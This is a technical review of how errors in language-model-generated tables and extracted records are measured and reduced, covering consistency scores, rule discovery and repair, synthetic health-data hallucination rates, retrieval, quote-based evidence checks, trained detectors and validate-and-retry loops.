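The most common checks on synthetic data compare each generated column with the real one, so they can miss every contradiction in a table. Suppose half the real customers live in Austin, Texas, and half in Boston, Massachusetts. A program that picks the city and state with separate coin tosses matches both columns on average, but half its rows pair a city with the wrong state. With 50 equally common states and one city in each, 98 percent of the rows would be wrong.

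CTGAN came close to this in the tests by Xu, Yousuf and colleagues. On the dataset of American places, it scored 0.83 out of 1 for matching individual columns, but 99.2 percent of its rows had coordinates in the wrong state. On the California data, PAFT matched the columns slightly less well than GReaT (0.83 against 0.89) but broke the geographical rule about a quarter as often.

Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025), in *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, proposed three scores for relations between columns:

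- The *Hierarchical Consistency Score* (HCS) covers groups of columns that have to fit together, such as a customer's city, state and country. It is the share of these combinations that are valid, averaged over all rows and groups.
- The *Multivariate Dependency Index* (MDI) is the share of rules about dates and arithmetic that hold. For example, the order date has to come before the delivery date, and the original price has to equal the quantity times the unit price.
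- The *Distributional Similarity Index* (DSI) is for relations that nobody can write down as a rule. It fits a statistical model to the data and compares how probable the generated and real rows are under it.

Researchers tested five generators on DataCo, a dataset of about 170,000 online orders with 41 columns. One was SMOTE, a simple method from 2002 that creates new rows by blending existing ones.

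| Generator | Match of individual columns | HCS | MDI | DSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 98.0% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 77.5% |
| CTGAN | 90.4% | 39.2% | 38.9% | 11.1% |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 33.1% | 16.1% | 59.1% | 68.4% |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 96.4% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 83.6% |
| GReaT | 89.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 85.6% |

TabSyn matched the individual columns well and scored 94.8 percent for correlations between pairs of columns, but more than a quarter of its combinations were invalid. One of its rows put Piedecuesta, a Colombian town, in the Chinese province of Henan. GReaT matched the columns less well but followed far more of the rules. A company that tested only the columns would choose TabSyn and get many more impossible addresses.

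GReaT made similar errors less often. It put the Chinese city of Zhuzhou in the wrong province, gave "13551" as the name of a German city, and recorded one order as arriving 12 hours before the customer placed it. Its HCS of 98 percent is an average over three groups of columns, so between 2 and 6 percent of its rows had at least one invalid combination.

These scores also need a check for copying, because a program that reproduced the original table would get 100 percent on HCS, and SMOTE's rows stay close to the real ones it blends. The results also come from a single dataset, though *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which no generator preserved both the functional and the logical dependencies in the data.

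*TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025), a larger benchmark, tested 13 generators on 29 datasets and ranked them very differently. Its main score, *global utility*, is based on programs trained on the generated rows to predict each column from all the others. The score compares how well these programs do on real rows with how well programs trained on real data do, averaged over all columns.

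On 23 real-world datasets, the language model GReaT scored only 0.20 on a scale adjusted to the best and worst generators, while three diffusion models, including TabDDPM and TabSyn, scored 0.72 to 0.73. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to language models having to put columns in a sequence, whereas diffusion models work on all of them at once. They think shuffling the column order does not solve the problem.

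The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. HCS tests strict rules, such as which country a city is in, and a language model may already have learned many of these. Global utility also covers loose relations, such as the one between age and income, which a generator can reproduce badly without writing any impossible rows. TabStruct also limited each generator to two hours per run, which may have hurt GReaT's results because it is slow.

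On two of the datasets, Hailfinder and Insurance, all ten published scores for GReaT, including the margins of error, are identical to those for GOGGLE, a completely different generator. This could be a copying mistake or a way of filling in missing results. Until someone repeats those runs, GReaT's low score is weaker evidence against language models than it appears.

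## Rules between columns, and whether impossible rows do harm

If developers can't stop a generator from writing impossible rows, they can filter or correct them afterwards. Shi and colleagues distinguish between filtering, which deletes bad rows, and correction, which changes their values. Filtering works well if there are few bad rows, but it can skew the table because generators break rules more often for some groups than for others. For example, GReaT misplaced a much larger share of its West Virginia rows than of its Colorado rows, so deleting the misplaced rows would leave too few from West Virginia.

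Both methods need a list of rules, and few tables come with one. Several recent systems use a language model to find the rules.

### Finding the rules

In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, from August 2026, Zhao, Guan and Liu have a language model propose rules and ordinary software test them. The model receives a description of the dataset, a summary of each column and 100 sample rows. It looks for three kinds of rule:

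- *Equations*, such as subtotal = unit price × quantity.
- *Linear inequalities*, such as delivery time ≥ order time.
- *Logical dependencies*, which limit the values of one column given the values of others. A postcode allows only one state, while a paid order for a digital product might allow delivery by email, by download or in an app.

The model writes each rule in a form that a program can run, such as a short Python function. The program applies the rule to every row of the real table and computes

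violation rate = rows that break the rule ÷ rows to which the rule applies

It keeps the rule if the rate is at most 0.5 percent, which allows for a few errors in the real data. A logical dependency must also apply to at least 0.5 percent of the rows, so that a handful of cases can't establish it.

If a rule fails, the program sends the model up to 20 rows that break it, and the model can try up to three times to revise the rule. Suppose the model proposes that the city determines the state. The counterexamples might show Portland in both Oregon and Maine, and the model could revise the rule to use the postcode. On a dataset about news articles, the system kept an average of 46 rules when it sent counterexamples and 19 when it didn't.

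To test the system, two annotators compiled 42 rules for three datasets. The researchers then changed single cells in valid rows so that each row broke exactly one rule. The table shows the share of broken rows caught by the rules the system discovered, compared with a baseline that asked the same model once and ran no tests.

| Kind of rule | GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna, full system | Claude Sonnet 5, one prompt | Claude Sonnet 5, full system |
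|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 95% | 100% | 92% | 99.6% |
| Linear inequalities | 68% | 83% | 63% | 92% |
| Logical dependencies | 44% | 97% | 44% | 96% |

The full system also asks the model several times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing.

### Repairing a row by hand

Suppose a generator writes this order:

| quantity | unit_price | total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 75 |

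The total should be 3 × 20 = 60. Changing any one of the three values would satisfy the equation:

- Set the total to 60.
- Set the unit price to 75 ÷ 3 = 25.
- Set the quantity to 75 ÷ 20 = 3.75, which makes no sense for whole items.

The equation doesn't determine which value to change. Zhao, Guan and Liu have the model write a repair function for each column, test these functions on the real table, and choose which column to repair across the whole synthetic table. They prefer repairs that keep each column's values distributed as in the real data. If the system chooses the total, the row becomes 3, 20, 60.

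Repairs can undo each other when rules share columns. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Type Relational Database Synthesis with Graph-Prompted Language Model*, give the example of an order with two items and a subtotal of 110. The first item has a quantity of 2, a price of 20 and an amount of 45. The second has an amount of 60. The software should correct the first amount to 2 × 20 = 40 and then the subtotal to 40 + 60 = 100. If it corrected the subtotal first, it would set it to 45 + 60 = 105, and correcting the amount would then make the subtotal wrong again.

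For this reason, Zhao, Guan and Liu repair equations before inequalities and then freeze every column that appears in a repaired equation. When they repaired the inequalities first on basketball statistics, 24 of 36 tables still broke some inequalities.

For inequalities, the software makes the smallest change that satisfies all of them, measured against how much each column normally varies. If an order is placed on day 6 and delivered on day 4, and both columns vary equally, the software moves both dates to day 5. The row is now possible, but every row repaired this way has a same-day delivery, so the table may have too many same-day deliveries. This step can also leave fractions in columns that should hold whole numbers.

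A repaired row can be consistent and still be false. Suppose the order above came from a real invoice for three drills at 25 each, and a model misread the price as 20. Changing the total to 60 would make the row consistent but leave it with two wrong values instead of one. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026) defines repair as restoring wrong values as closely as possible to the true ones. The software doesn't know the true values, so in extraction a failed equation is a reason to check the invoice again. A synthetic row has no true values, so 3, 20, 60 and 3, 25, 75 are equally acceptable if both are realistic.

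### What "zero violations" covers

Zhao, Guan and Liu repaired tables from four generators, none of them a language model, on seven datasets. In the five datasets that had equations, 98 to 100 percent of the rows broke at least one before repair. These violations are less serious than they sound, because a generator that produces the total as a separate number will almost never match the exact product, even if it comes close. Up to 66 percent of the rows broke a logical dependency, and up to 78 percent broke an inequality.

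After repair, no row broke any rules, and the distributions of individual columns hardly changed. Programs trained on the repaired rows predicted real data better than before on four datasets and slightly worse on the other three.

"Zero violations" means the rows pass the rules that the system found, kept and could repair. The system can't enforce a rule that the model never proposed. On the news data, the system found between 0 and 17 inequalities, depending on which part of the real table it received, and when it found none, it could count no violations of them. It also discards a true rule if errors in the real data break it too often. A logical dependency covers only the combinations of values it lists, so other combinations pass automatically. The method doesn't cover rules that compare rows, such as a ban on duplicate order numbers.

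The system can also keep a rule that holds in the dataset but not in general. One of the 42 rules in the test, for a survey on anxiety, requires everyone in the highest anxiety band to consume at least 294 mg of caffeine. The rule applies to 651 of the survey's 11,000 people. A very anxious person could avoid coffee, but enforcing this rule would change that person's row.

Sun and colleagues set a stricter statistical test in REMIX, a system from November 2026 that repairs rows written by a small language model. A larger model proposes the rules. REMIX accepts a rule only if the upper confidence limit on its true violation rate is within a set tolerance. If a rule holds in all n sampled rows, the upper limit U satisfies

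(1 − U)ⁿ = α

where α is the accepted risk of error in one test. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent with up to 20 candidate rules and three rounds of testing, α has to be 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.0008. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, a rule would then have to hold in 1,415 sampled rows without a single exception. This limits how many unreliable rules the system accepts, but it doesn't help to find missing ones.

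### Leaving the rules out of the generator's work

Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025), in *LLM-TabLogic*, avoid most repairs by removing everything from the table that a rule can compute. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the column names and descriptions, but no rows, and lists which columns depend on which.
2. Software removes the dependent columns. For example, it can keep the city but drop the country, and keep the quantity and price but drop the total.
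3. A diffusion model learns the shorter table and generates new rows.
4. Software restores the missing columns by looking up the country and multiplying the quantity by the price.

The total can't contradict the price because the diffusion model never generates a total. On the DataCo orders, 99.9 percent of the combinations of places and products were valid, and 99.95 percent of the rules about dates and arithmetic held. Both scores are slightly above GReaT's and far above TabSyn's.

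The first step is the weak point. Zhao, Guan and Liu's software would catch the mistake about Portland by testing it on real rows. A model that sees only column names can't run that test, and the last step would then put every customer from Portland in the same state. Long and colleagues tested GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model from around the start of 2025 on a private purchasing dataset, and the relations the models named scored an F1 of 0.93 and 0.98. But GPT-4 scored only 0.71 to 0.82 on the same dataset when the researchers varied the randomness of its output, and they don't explain the difference.

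A developer with access to the generator can also build the rules into it. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) adds a layer that forces each row to satisfy a given set of rules. On the House dataset, the layer reduced the share of linear rules that five generators broke in the average row from half to zero.

In *Synthesis Without Training*, Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026) replace the generator with an ordinary program. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the program from statistics about the real table, and the program produces the rows and enforces the rules. The researchers tested it on census data in which each of 16 education levels has its own code. The program never mismatched a level and its code, while REaLTabFormer, a language model trained on the table, did so in 0.009 percent of its rows, or about 3 out of 32,561. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues argue that such rare errors can be worse than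 frequent ones because spot checks miss them.

The program's rows obeyed every known rule but were much less useful for prediction than REaLTabFormer's. On a dataset about forests, a classifier trained on the program's rows had an AUC of 0.467, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while the same kind of classifier trained on REaLTabFormer's rows reached 0.937. The program had picked the type of forest without using the columns that determine it.

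### Synthetic patients who match nobody

El Emam and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, asked whether a table full of hallucinated records can still be useful. They made 6,354 training sets of 10,000 records each by selecting different columns from 12 large health datasets, such as hospital discharges and a birth registry. They then trained seven generators on each set.

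Three of the seven generators were based on decision trees or Bayesian networks, and the other four were neural networks, including CTGAN. None was a language model, so the study provides no direct evidence about tables that language models write.

El Emam and colleagues treated each full dataset as the population and counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if it matched nobody in it. They grouped numbers into ranges before comparing records. If S is the set of synthetic records and P the population,

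hallucination rate = |S \ P| ÷ |S|

where S \ P means the records in S that are not in P. The median rate was 99.1 percent.

They then trained programs on the synthetic records to predict a medical outcome and tested them on real patients. For most generators, the hallucination rate had no detectable effect on the programs' AUC. In the worst case, AUC fell by 0.0002 for each percentage point of hallucination, or 0.02 as the rate goes from 0 to 100 percent. The paper's abstract gives the 0.0002 without saying that it is per percentage point, which makes the effect look a hundred times smaller than it is.

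Even 0.02 is a small loss, but the overall loss from using synthetic data was sometimes much larger. With boosted decision trees, one of the two prediction methods, training on synthetic records instead of real ones lowered the median AUC on all 12 datasets, by between 0.016 and 0.187. The hallucination rate explains little of this loss.

The design also made an effect hard to find. The hallucination rate varied enough for the analysis in only a fifth of the 44,478 trained generators. The researchers varied it by adding columns that the prediction task didn't require, such as further diagnoses or medications. An odd value in one of these columns makes the whole record a hallucination but is unlikely to cause errors in the prediction program. El Emam and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

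### New or impossible?

The 99.1 percent figure is so high mainly because of the definition. A table with 20 columns and five possible values in each has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible rows. The largest of the 12 datasets covers about 4 million people, so nearly all of those rows would match nobody, even though many would describe plausible patients.

Turing's method for estimating unseen facts, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, can also be applied to patient records. The share of real patients whose combination of values is unique estimates the chance that the next real patient will match nobody already in the data. If 95 percent are unique, and every record that matches no patient in the data counts as a hallucination, even a perfect generator would have a hallucination rate of about 95 percent. A generator that copied its training records would have a rate of zero,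 but it would violate the patients' privacy.

The rate therefore mixes new records with impossible ones. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, a study of cancer registries, illustrates the difference. It classes a prostate tumour in a man as common, a breast tumour in a man as improbable but plausible, and a prostate tumour in a woman as impossible. The next table applies both standards to four imagined synthetic records.

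| Synthetic record | Matches someone in the population? | Hallucination by the study's definition? | Breaks a medical rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a prostate tumour | Yes | No | No |
| Man with a breast tumour | No | Yes | No |
| Woman with a prostate tumour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Woman with a prostate tumour, same as a miscoded real record | Yes | No | Yes |

El Emam and colleagues chose exact matching because it needs no threshold and no medical expert to write rules for each dataset. They argue that it also catches every implausible record, but the last row shows an exception. Real registries also contain implausible records, some caused by coding errors.

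Narrower definitions can have the same problem. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) counts any pair of values absent from a German cancer dataset as a violation. This works for a diagnosis code and its three-digit short form, where only 556 of 60,048 possible pairs are valid. TabDDPM broke this rule in about 1 percent of a million rows. But the study also applies the test to age groups and diagnoses, where 199 of 1,944 possible pairs are absent. Some of those pairs may just be rare cancers at unusual ages.

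### When impossible rows matter

Studies that measured broken rules directly are more informative about impossible rows. On the DataCo orders, more than a quarter of TabSyn's combinations were invalid, compared with 0.1 percent for Long and colleagues' method. Yet having fewer invalid combinations hardly helped programs trained on the two tables, which had AUCs of 0.716 and 0.719, compared with 0.882 for a program trained on real orders.

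Repair made a big difference on one of Zhao, Guan and Liu's datasets, where the task was to predict a steel plant's electricity use. Predictions improved for all four generators, and for the worst one, R² rose from −0.85 to 0.91. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and below zero for predictions worse than always guessing the average. The improvement is probably because a repaired equation links carbon emissions to electricity use. Broken rules seem to matter for prediction mainly when they involve the column being predicted.

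The health study's finding applies to training a program to predict a yes-or-no outcome from many columns, most of them categorical. A developer should still test the program on real patients. El Emam and colleagues expect simple statistics about single columns to be safe too, though they didn't test this. They warn that synthetic patients may be riskier as a comparison group in a clinical trial, where researchers match them individually to real ones.

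The finding doesn't cover uses where single rows matter. A delivery simulation can fail on one parcel that arrives before it was ordered, and a count of cancers by sex will be wrong if it includes women with prostate tumours. The finding also doesn't cover extraction, where each record describes a real person. An invented allergy in a patient's file can harm that patient even if the file as a whole is useful for prediction.

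## Retrieval and checking values against the source

An invented allergy can satisfy every consistency rule between columns, so catching it requires evidence from outside the record. Software can fetch that evidence before the model writes the record, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or *retrieval* for short. It can also compare the finished values with a source.

### Fetching names that exist

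The clearest measurements of retrieval for records come from *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024). It describes a system, no longer current, built at ServiceNow, whose software automates office procedures. A user might ask the system to log every new issue and copy it into another table. The model then writes a workflow as a JSON record with a trigger, a list of steps and sometimes the name of a database table. If the model invents a step or a table, the workflow can't run. The full list of steps is too long for a prompt because there are tens of thousands of them, and customers can add their own.

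A second, much smaller model, the *retriever*, picks likely candidates. It turns the request, and every step and table, into lists of numbers called vectors. Software then looks for the steps and tables whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the request's. The training data were about 15,000 pairs of a request and a step, and 1,500 pairs of a request and a table. If D is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, training tries to minimize

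- ½ × D² for a pair that belongs together
- ½ × max(0, ½ − D)² for a pair that doesn't

The first term pulls matching pairs together, and the second pushes non-matching pairs apart until the distance D between them reaches ½. Training raised the share of needed steps that appeared in the top 15 suggestions from 43 to 74 percent, and the share of needed tables that appeared in the top ten from 17 to 77 percent.

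The suggestions go into the prompt ahead of the request. In simplified form:

```
Tables:  issue, problem
Steps:   log, update_record, create_record
Request: log each new issue and copy it to the problem table
```

The model can now copy `log` and `create_record` from the list and ignore `update_record`. The list leaves out the most common steps, which the model learns during training.

Béchard and Marquez Ayala trained versions of StarCoderBase, an open code model released in 2023, with and without these suggestions and tested them on 157 requests from expert users. The table shows the share of names that did not exist.

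| Model size (parameters) | Invented steps, without → with retrieval | Invented tables, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7% → 7.2% | 19.2% → 4.4% |
| 3 billion | 14.0% → 1.7% | 21.4% → 3.0% |
| 7 billion | 13.7% → 1.9% | 20.6% → 4.2% |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0% → 4.0% | 19.4% → 1.6% |

Retrieval did much less to make the steps correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap between its steps and the expected ones rose only from 0.669 to 0.672, although the share of fully correct triggers rose from 55 to 66 percent. In one example, the retriever missed the step for sending a Slack message, so the model used a general notification step. Because that step exists, a check for invented names would not catch the error. Except for common names, the training prompts always contained the right names, so the model had no practice with incomplete lists.

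The researchers also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on workflows from five other deployments, where between 7 and 76 percent of the steps were absent from the training data. With suggestions, it invented 1.8 percent of the steps and 6.6 percent of the tables. Without them, the figures were 2.0 and 42.8 percent. It invented few steps without suggestions because it mostly kept to those it knew from training. Unlike the first comparison, this one removed the suggestions from a model trained with retrieval, so it doesn't show how a model trained without retrieval would have done on these workflows.

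### What better retrieval would add

Later versions of the system also filled in the details of each step, such as which column to change. In *Generating a Low-code Complete Workflow via Task Decomposition and RAG* (2024), Marquez Ayala and Béchard describe a model that writes an outline, then completes the steps one by one. It can request suggestions partway through by writing a special marker. Column names were hard to find because a user may write "set it to false" without naming the column.

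Bechard and Marquez Ayala (2025), in *Multi-task retriever fine-tuning for domain-specific and efficient RAG*, trained one retriever to find several kinds of name, including those of workflow steps, tables and columns. On workflows from ten other deployments, it found 90 percent of the steps and 90 percent of the tables, but only 60 percent of the column names. An ordinary keyword search found 82, 79 and 26 percent, respectively.

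Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, tested how much the retriever's misses mattered by putting every required step on the list, as a perfect retriever would. On 108 requests, the similarity between the generated and expected outlines rose from 77.5 to 78.8 percent for their own 12-billion-parameter model and from 70.5 to 74.7 percent for GPT-4o. They conclude that most errors come from the model. That is a fair conclusion for outlines, which need only step names, but the experiment did not cover column names, 40 percent of which the retriever missed.

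Retrieval can also supply worked examples. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, had models turn conversations between nurses and patients into records with 193 possible kinds of observation. For each conversation, software found similar ones in a training set and put them in the prompt with their correct records. When the prompt also contained the full schema, adding these examples raised GPT-5.2's recall from 73.2 to 82.0 percent but lowered its precision from 82.0 to 78.6 percent. For every 100 true observations, the model returned about nine more correct ones and six more wrong ones. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, returned about 15 more correct observations per 100, with almost no increase in wrong ones. The scores don't separate invented observations from real ones with the wrong value.

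### Retrieval with constrained decoding

A developer can combine retrieval with constrained decoding, also called guided decoding. In *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) had two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, answer questions from Turkish legal documents and cite each document's identifier in a fixed format. Across three tools that enforced the format, between 0.06 and 3.2 percent of the references were false. Llama's rate fell from about 3 percent to below 0.6 percent when the prompt included one or two example exchanges.

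These figures don't show what enforcement contributed, because the study has no run without it. They also need checking, because a post about the study on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, repeats the paper's table but gives false-reference rates in its text of 100, 99.3 and 8.9 percent for the three tools when the prompt had no examples.

A stricter combination would turn the retrieved names into an enum, so the model could write only names that exist. As Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out, a grammar can guarantee that a step exists but doesn't help the model choose the right one. The enum would also block the right name whenever the retriever missed it, so it would need an escape value.

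Retrieval can't supply an answer that no document contains. Suppose the ticket software searches the staff directory for Marta Oduya. If it finds her entry, the model can copy her employee ID. If Marta is a contractor without an ID, a search that always returns the closest entries will put other people's IDs in the prompt. Requiring the `employee_id` field then makes the model more likely to copy one of them. The developer should set a minimum similarity for search results and let the field be null.

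### A quote for every value

The second approach is to make the model cite a source for each value. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data about batteries, requires the model to return four things for each field: a value or an abstention, a word-for-word quote, the document the quote came from and a confidence score. Unless the model abstains, the quote must occur in the document and the value must follow from the quote.

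An ordinary text search can test whether a quote occurs in the source. Testing whether the quote entails the value is harder because it depends on meaning. *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for medical reviews, leaves that judgment to people, who can open any value to see its quote and page.

Evidence can also be a location on a page, which is useful for scans. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues scored locations as well as values in the July 2026 benchmark from LlamaIndex. A location counted only if the value was correct and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area they covered. The best system, LlamaIndex's own, reached an F1 of 84.9 percent for the right page but only 46.4 percent for the right box. The general models and coding agents scored zero because they return no locations by default.

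Quoted evidence needs checking too. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of chemistry articles, compared 653 evidence snippets with their sources. About half matched closely, while 115 had no word-for-word overlap. The numbers were much more reliable. Of 235 extracted values, 216 appeared in the article as written, and 15 more appeared there but were under the wrong key in the record, an error that a search for the number alone would miss.

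### When the right text is in the wrong field

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such an error. The researchers had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus fill in 76 fields from Chinese records of a satellite vibration test. The fields included the response limit, which is the level of shaking that no part should exceed, and the abort limit, at which the equipment stops the test.

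The records gave a response limit of 65 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. They also mentioned emergency stops but gave no abort limit, so the correct value was null. Qwen-plus filled in 65 g for both. In simplified English, its record looked like this:

```json
{
  "response_limit": {
    "value": "65 g",
    "quote": "The response limit is 65 g."
  },
  "abort_limit": {
    "value": "65 g",
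    "quote": "The response limit is 65 g."
  }
}
```

| Check | `response_limit` | `abort_limit` |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quote occur in the source? | Pass | Pass |
| Does the quote contain the value? | Pass | Pass |
| Does the quote contain wording for this field? | Pass | Fail |

Only the third check catches the error. The measurement files show abort limits of 81.83 g and 129.69 g, which confirms that 65 g was wrong.

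Without a request for quotes, Qwen-plus made this mistake in all five versions of the records that the researchers tried. Asking for quotes prevented the mistake in three versions. In the other two, the value passed the general checks, but a rule requiring the quote to contain words about aborting removed it. Even that rule depends on what the model quotes, since a longer quote that included the sentence about emergency stops might have passed.

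The full set of checks removed 61 values across both models and all five versions, but 53 of them were correct, many with incomplete or shortened quotes. In the worst case, DeepSeek's recall fell from 100 to 89 percent on a version with a changed layout. Wu and colleagues finished the field-specific rules after seeing the models' errors, so the rules may work less well on other documents.

A milder option is to score the evidence for a value instead of deleting the value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives an illustrative formula for the total on a claim document: 0.30 for finding the number in the source, 0.40 for finding it next to the right label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible amount. A correct total scores 1. A subtotal copied by mistake would lose the 0.40 for the label and score 0.60. The weights are reasonable, but the example includes no measurements.

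Checking each value against a quote from the source also misses errors in how values relate to each other. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2 percent of the values in one test but put only 53.4 percent in the right place. Most misplaced values in the study's synthetic tests moved as part of a whole record, such as a student listed under the wrong class. The student's name and grade would still match the source.

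### Matching by meaning

String checks reject correct values that are worded differently from the source, as happened in Barali and Paudel's tests of padded lists. Software can reduce this problem by converting dates and units to a standard form before comparing them, but that doesn't help with calculated values. *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026) describes a value that appeared to be the average of 48 table entries, and the source paper had no sentence stating it that could be quoted.

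A language model can compare meanings, but it can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek and Qwen-plus each check the other's record for errors. DeepSeek found five of Qwen-plus's seven known errors and raised no false alarms. Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and flagged 13 correct fields as wrong. In three versions, it recommended the same false abort limit it had written in its own record.

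Karim and Uzuner had GPT-5.2 review its own record against the conversation, removing unsupported observations and adding missing ones. Precision barely changed, from 78.59 to 78.62 percent.

### Trained detectors

A developer can also train a model specifically to find unsupported text. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for this purpose, built from dialogues in which models call online tools. The task is the reverse of extraction, since the source is a JSON record from a tool and the detector has to find errors in a prose answer based on it.

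Many of the examples start with a correct answer and a change to the source. This shows exactly which words in the answer have become wrong, without anyone having to mark them. The dataset has four types of error:

- **Answer mismatch.** Software replaces values in the JSON with values from similar tool calls. In one case the answer gives a colour's red component as 184, and the edited JSON has 95. Another version changes a whole branch of the JSON, such as every analyst rating for one company.
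- **Overgeneration.** Software deletes fields from the JSON, then marks the values in the answer that have lost their support.
- **Missing tool.** A model adds an offer to do something that none of the available tools can do.
- **Undergeneration.** The answer leaves out information that the user needed.

GPT-OSS-120B made further edits, and four small open models supplied natural errors, which other models labelled. For the test set, Ivanov and colleagues kept an example only if at least two of three judge models accepted its label, which left 11,606 examples. Ten people then reviewed 500 of them and agreed with 90 to 97 percent of the labels, depending on the type.

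The team also removed accidental clues. At first, 99 percent of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have recognized them without reading the source.

The next table gives average F1 scores for finding the incorrect words in an answer and for classifying the whole answer. RAGTruth is an earlier dataset of errors in text based on retrieved documents, and HAD is the dataset by Xu, Hu and colleagues with 11 categories.

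| Detector | Wrong words | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on HAD | 34.3 | 65.5 |

A small model trained on the right kind of text beat much larger ones, but training on other kinds of text helped far less. Answer mismatches were the hardest errors for the best detector to locate, with an F1 of 71.8, and they are the errors most similar to a wrong value in a record.

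Developers will probably see lower scores in practice. The score for wrong words covers only answers where the detector identified the right type of error. The training and test examples also come from the same editing methods, and the main results don't include separate scores for natural errors.

*VERDICT* (2026), a system from Quantiphi, works directly on extracted records. A small model that reads images searches the page for the place that supports each value, and a second component estimates how reliable the value is. On documents similar to the training data, using the small model's internal states instead of its output probabilities raised the AUC for detecting wrong values from 0.73 to 0.91.

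### Which errors each check can catch

The entries below assume extraction from a source and combine the results above with how each check works.

| Check | Invented value | Source text in the wrong field | Missing value | Correct values it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a name in a list | Yes | Only if the field has its own list | No | Names missing from the list |
| Search the source for the value | Usually | No | No | Reworded or calculated values |
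| Check the quote and the value in it | Usually | Rarely | No | Values with shortened quotes |
| Also require wording for the field | Usually | Often | No | Values that the source describes in unexpected words |
| Ask a model to compare meanings | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Varies by model |
| Use a trained detector | Often, if the training data are similar | Untested as a separate type | Only if trained on omissions | Varies by training data |
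| Compare two models' records | Unless both models agree on it | Unless both models agree on it | Unless both models omit it | Values the second model gets wrong |

Searching the source document for a value can fail to catch an invented one, because the same value may appear there by chance. This is more likely with short values, such as the number 2, which most long documents contain somewhere.

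Missing values need a different check because there is no quote to examine. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding 19 errors to a record, 16 of them in fields that a later calculation used. One error omitted one of the three directions of shaking, and another listed one aborted run instead of two. The quote check missed both because the remaining entries all had genuine quotes. Comparing the record with the other model's version caught them.

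The researchers required the two models to agree and used the measurement files and quotes to settle disagreements. This stopped all 16 errors and none of the 23 correct records. Requiring the quote check to pass as well stopped four of the correct records. The records all came from one test campaign, and nearly all the errors were artificial. Requiring agreement would not catch an error if both models misread a document in the same way.

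## Error messages, repeated sampling and fine-tuning

When a record fails a check, software can send the error back to the model and ask for a new record. A developer can also run the same extraction several times and look for values that change between runs, or fine-tune the model to make fewer errors. Only some of these methods add information about whether a value is true.

### The validate-and-retry loop

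Many programs that need schema-valid records use a retry loop. The code of *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, includes one built on Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema. It works like this:

1. The software sends the model the schema and the task.
2. The model returns a record as text.
3. Pydantic parses the text and checks it against the schema.
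4. If the record passes, the loop ends and the program receives the record.
5. If it fails, the software sends back a list of the errors, and the model tries again.

The default is three retries, so the model has four attempts in all.

The validator for clinical records in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) checks whether each required field is present, has the right type, uses an allowed value, follows the format for diagnosis and procedure codes, and lies within a numeric range. The repair prompt contains the original case, the model's record, the errors and the schema, so the model can correct the failing fields without rewriting the rest.

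Validation error messages work well for errors of form. If the model wrote a price as "$4.98" where the schema requires a number, the message gives the field and the expected type, and the model already has the right price. But the validator doesn't have the source, so its message can't include the right value or indicate whether the source contains one.

Suppose the model correctly notices that Marta gave no employee ID and writes null. The original ticket schema requires a string, so the error message would be something like this:

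```
employee_id: expected a string, received null
```

The model can satisfy this message by inventing an ID such as "KT418C", which would pass validation and end the loop. The validator would then have accepted a false record after rejecting an accurate one.

### Sending short lists back

Barali and Paudel measured this effect on lists. Whenever a model returned fewer entries than the minimum shown in the schema, they sent the reply back once with the validation error. The table gives the results for documents with fewer true items than the minimum. A list could be too long even before the retry, for instance if it had two entries for a document with one item and the minimum was three.

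| Model | Lists sent back | Too long before | Too long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 639 | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 508 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 419 | 21.5% | 81.6% |
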